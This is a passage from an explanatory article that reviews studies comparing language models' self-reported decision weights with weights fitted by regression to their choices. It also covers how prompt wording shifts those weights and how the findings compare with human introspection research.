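The first row shows that common sense could not have produced the reports in the second and third. But a correlation of 0.54 means that GPT-4o's reports accounted for only 29% of the variance in its fitted weights. Some of the remaining variance comes from the regressions, because 50 choices give imprecise estimates. Even if estimation error explains the whole gap between the fitted weights and the agents' real ones, correcting for it would raise the correlation to only about 0.64 (0.54 / 0.84).

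The carry-over to new agents is harder to interpret. The models' own preferences probably resemble most people's, so a model could guess them without any information about how it decides. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale. If a model reports 80 for price to mean that price matters a great deal, its report looks badly wrong when the fitted weight is −80. Training examples with negative weights would correct this mistake without giving the model better information about its own choices.

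### Preferences that nobody trained

Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to follow a weighted sum, so a regression of the same form was bound to fit if the training worked. A model's own preferences could have another form, such as giving weight to free cancellation only when a room is expensive. A regression without interactions would blend the two cases, as the additive mimic did with weekday and weekend bike rentals. The model's report would then look inaccurate even if it described the rule correctly. Plunkett and colleagues used the same formula for the new agents but do not report how well it predicted the models' choices.

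In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two drugs, policies or software products. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, and neither option was better on every attribute. Logistic regressions fitted to the models' choices on 400 problems predicted 80.4% of their choices on 100 new ones, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all attributes equally.

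Predictions of the language models' choices have little room to improve because the models answer inconsistently. Freedman and Toni presented each problem in several orders and repeated each version. Two answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time. By a rough calculation, no formula that uses only the attributes could predict much more than 85% of such choices.

Freedman and Toni looked for interactions by estimating a separate probability for each combination of differences between the options. This raised accuracy only to 80.6%, so interactions seem to have mattered little. But the test was weak, because the 400 training problems provided fewer than two per combination on average (232 combinations are possible, counting mirror images as one). A linear formula can also predict well when the rule behind the choices is not linear, as in Goldberg's example of size, shape and colour.

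*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic task, 240 choices between hotel rooms in Hong Kong, and converted each fitted weight into a price. For example, if a harbour view raises the log-odds of choosing a room by 0.5 and every extra HK$100 lowers them by 0.1, the view is worth HK$500. The measure of fit, the pseudo-R², is 0 if the rooms' attributes don't help to predict the choices and 1 if they predict them perfectly.

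| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People in an earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-R² | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.92 | – |
| Access to the hotel club | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 | HK$437 |
| Free cancellation | HK$1,616 | HK$712 | HK$439 | HK$122 |
| Harbour view | HK$511 | HK$116 | HK$264 | HK$771 |
| Harbour view, with the two rooms in reverse order | HK$193 | HK$365 | HK$241 | – |

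The formula fit Gemini's choices very well, even considering that Reusens and colleagues measured the fit on the same choices they used to estimate the weights. It fit smaller models' choices badly. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room, so its choices contained no information about what it valued.

### What wording does to the weights

The last two rows of the table differ only in which room came first, but GPT-4o's price for a harbour view tripled. Changing the descriptions had an even more consistent effect. When Reusens and colleagues removed the prompt's mention of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails, the value of club access fell by about half for all three models. When they added a passage about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view, the view's value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two.

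A fitted weight depends on how the prompt words the attribute, just as a SHAP value depends on how the feature is coded. A hotel could exploit this by writing longer descriptions of the amenities it wants to sell.

Information about the user can make the regression fail. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so Reusens and colleagues could not estimate the weights on anything but price. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, the estimated value of club access rose to HK$92,562. This figure is probably an artefact, because the method divides each weight by the weight on price, which produces enormous values when price hardly affects the choice.

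### When the stated reason and the formula disagree

Freedman and Toni also had the models name the most important attribute behind each choice. They compared it with the attribute that contributed most (weight times difference) to the option the formula predicted. The two matched 61.0% of the time, ranging from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software without extended reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policy with it.

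The 61% makes agreement look somewhat worse than it is, because the formula predicted the wrong option in about a fifth of cases, where the model's reason for its actual choice could hardly match. In a further analysis, Freedman and Toni avoided this problem by finding the attribute that contributed most to the option the model chose. The stated reason differed from this attribute in 42% of the cases where the top two attributes contributed almost equally, but in only 11% of those where one was clearly ahead.

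However, a model can often match the formula just by giving a plausible reason. If the attribute levels are drawn evenly, each option is better on exactly one attribute in about a quarter of the problems, so the only plausible reason for the choice is the one that matches the formula. By a rough calculation, naming a random attribute that favours the chosen option would match the formula a little over half the time. That isn't far below the overall figure of 61%, which is therefore weak evidence that the models' self-reports are based on what actually drives their choices.

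Changing the options is a better test. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the model's self-report differed from the formula on which attribute mattered, and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the formula's attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the self-reported attribute. Setting the attribute to "medium" for both options gave similar results (59.6% and 30.6%). The formula was the better guide to what would change a decision, though the self-reports were somewhat informative. These cases come from only three combinations of model and topic.

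### Where accurate reports come from

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the fine-tuning experiment on open Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Models of all sizes learned to choose by the trained weights, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest began to report those weights accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain why.

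Atkinson and colleagues then followed a tuned version of the largest model through training. At an early checkpoint, its fitted weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the trained weights but only 0.25 with its own reports. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83 respectively, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Self-reports would have badly misled an analyst at the early checkpoint, while the regression would have worked at both. The early reports were considerably better when the model could reason before answering, though the researchers tried this in only one training run.

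To find out why the reports improved, researchers estimated how much each part of the fine-tuning contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that did not. All 64 chose well. The average similarity between the two sets of contributions was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns. This suggests that accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. But the two groups' similarity scores overlap, so a low score for a single model doesn't show that its reports are wrong.

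In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are more sceptical. They accept that Plunkett and colleagues' models could not have inferred the random weights from the prompt, but point out that the models may be reporting stored self-knowledge without monitoring their decisions. For example, fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might teach a model to choose large condos and, separately, to describe Macbeth as someone who likes them. Plunkett and colleagues also leave this possibility open.

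Singh and colleagues also show that some apparent self-knowledge needs no access to a model's internal values. An earlier test asked models to predict how strongly they favoured a fact they knew, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt. The right answers were calculated from the models' internal values. Llama 3 70B picked the right one of three answers 46% of the time. A linear classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time.

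A stored description is as useful to an analyst as real monitoring, as long as it stays accurate. But further training could change the model's choices without updating the description, so the analyst would need to compare the reports with new choices after every update.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films and then report their weights on nine attributes. The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. Other people, paid for accuracy, saw all of someone's choices and estimated that person's weights. Their estimates correlated less well with the fitted weights, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers apparently knew something that their choices did not reveal.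 A similar test for privileged knowledge in language models would give one model's choices to another and compare the second model's estimates with the first model's self-reports.

Morris and colleagues also found that only 40% of people combined all the attributes in a weighted sum. The rest took shortcuts, such as relying on a single attribute. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used the weighted sum, which probably led them to misjudge how well people know their own decisions, according to Morris and colleagues. Anyone comparing a language model's report with a regression could make the same mistake, and should test whether a different rule predicts the choices better before concluding that the report is wrong.
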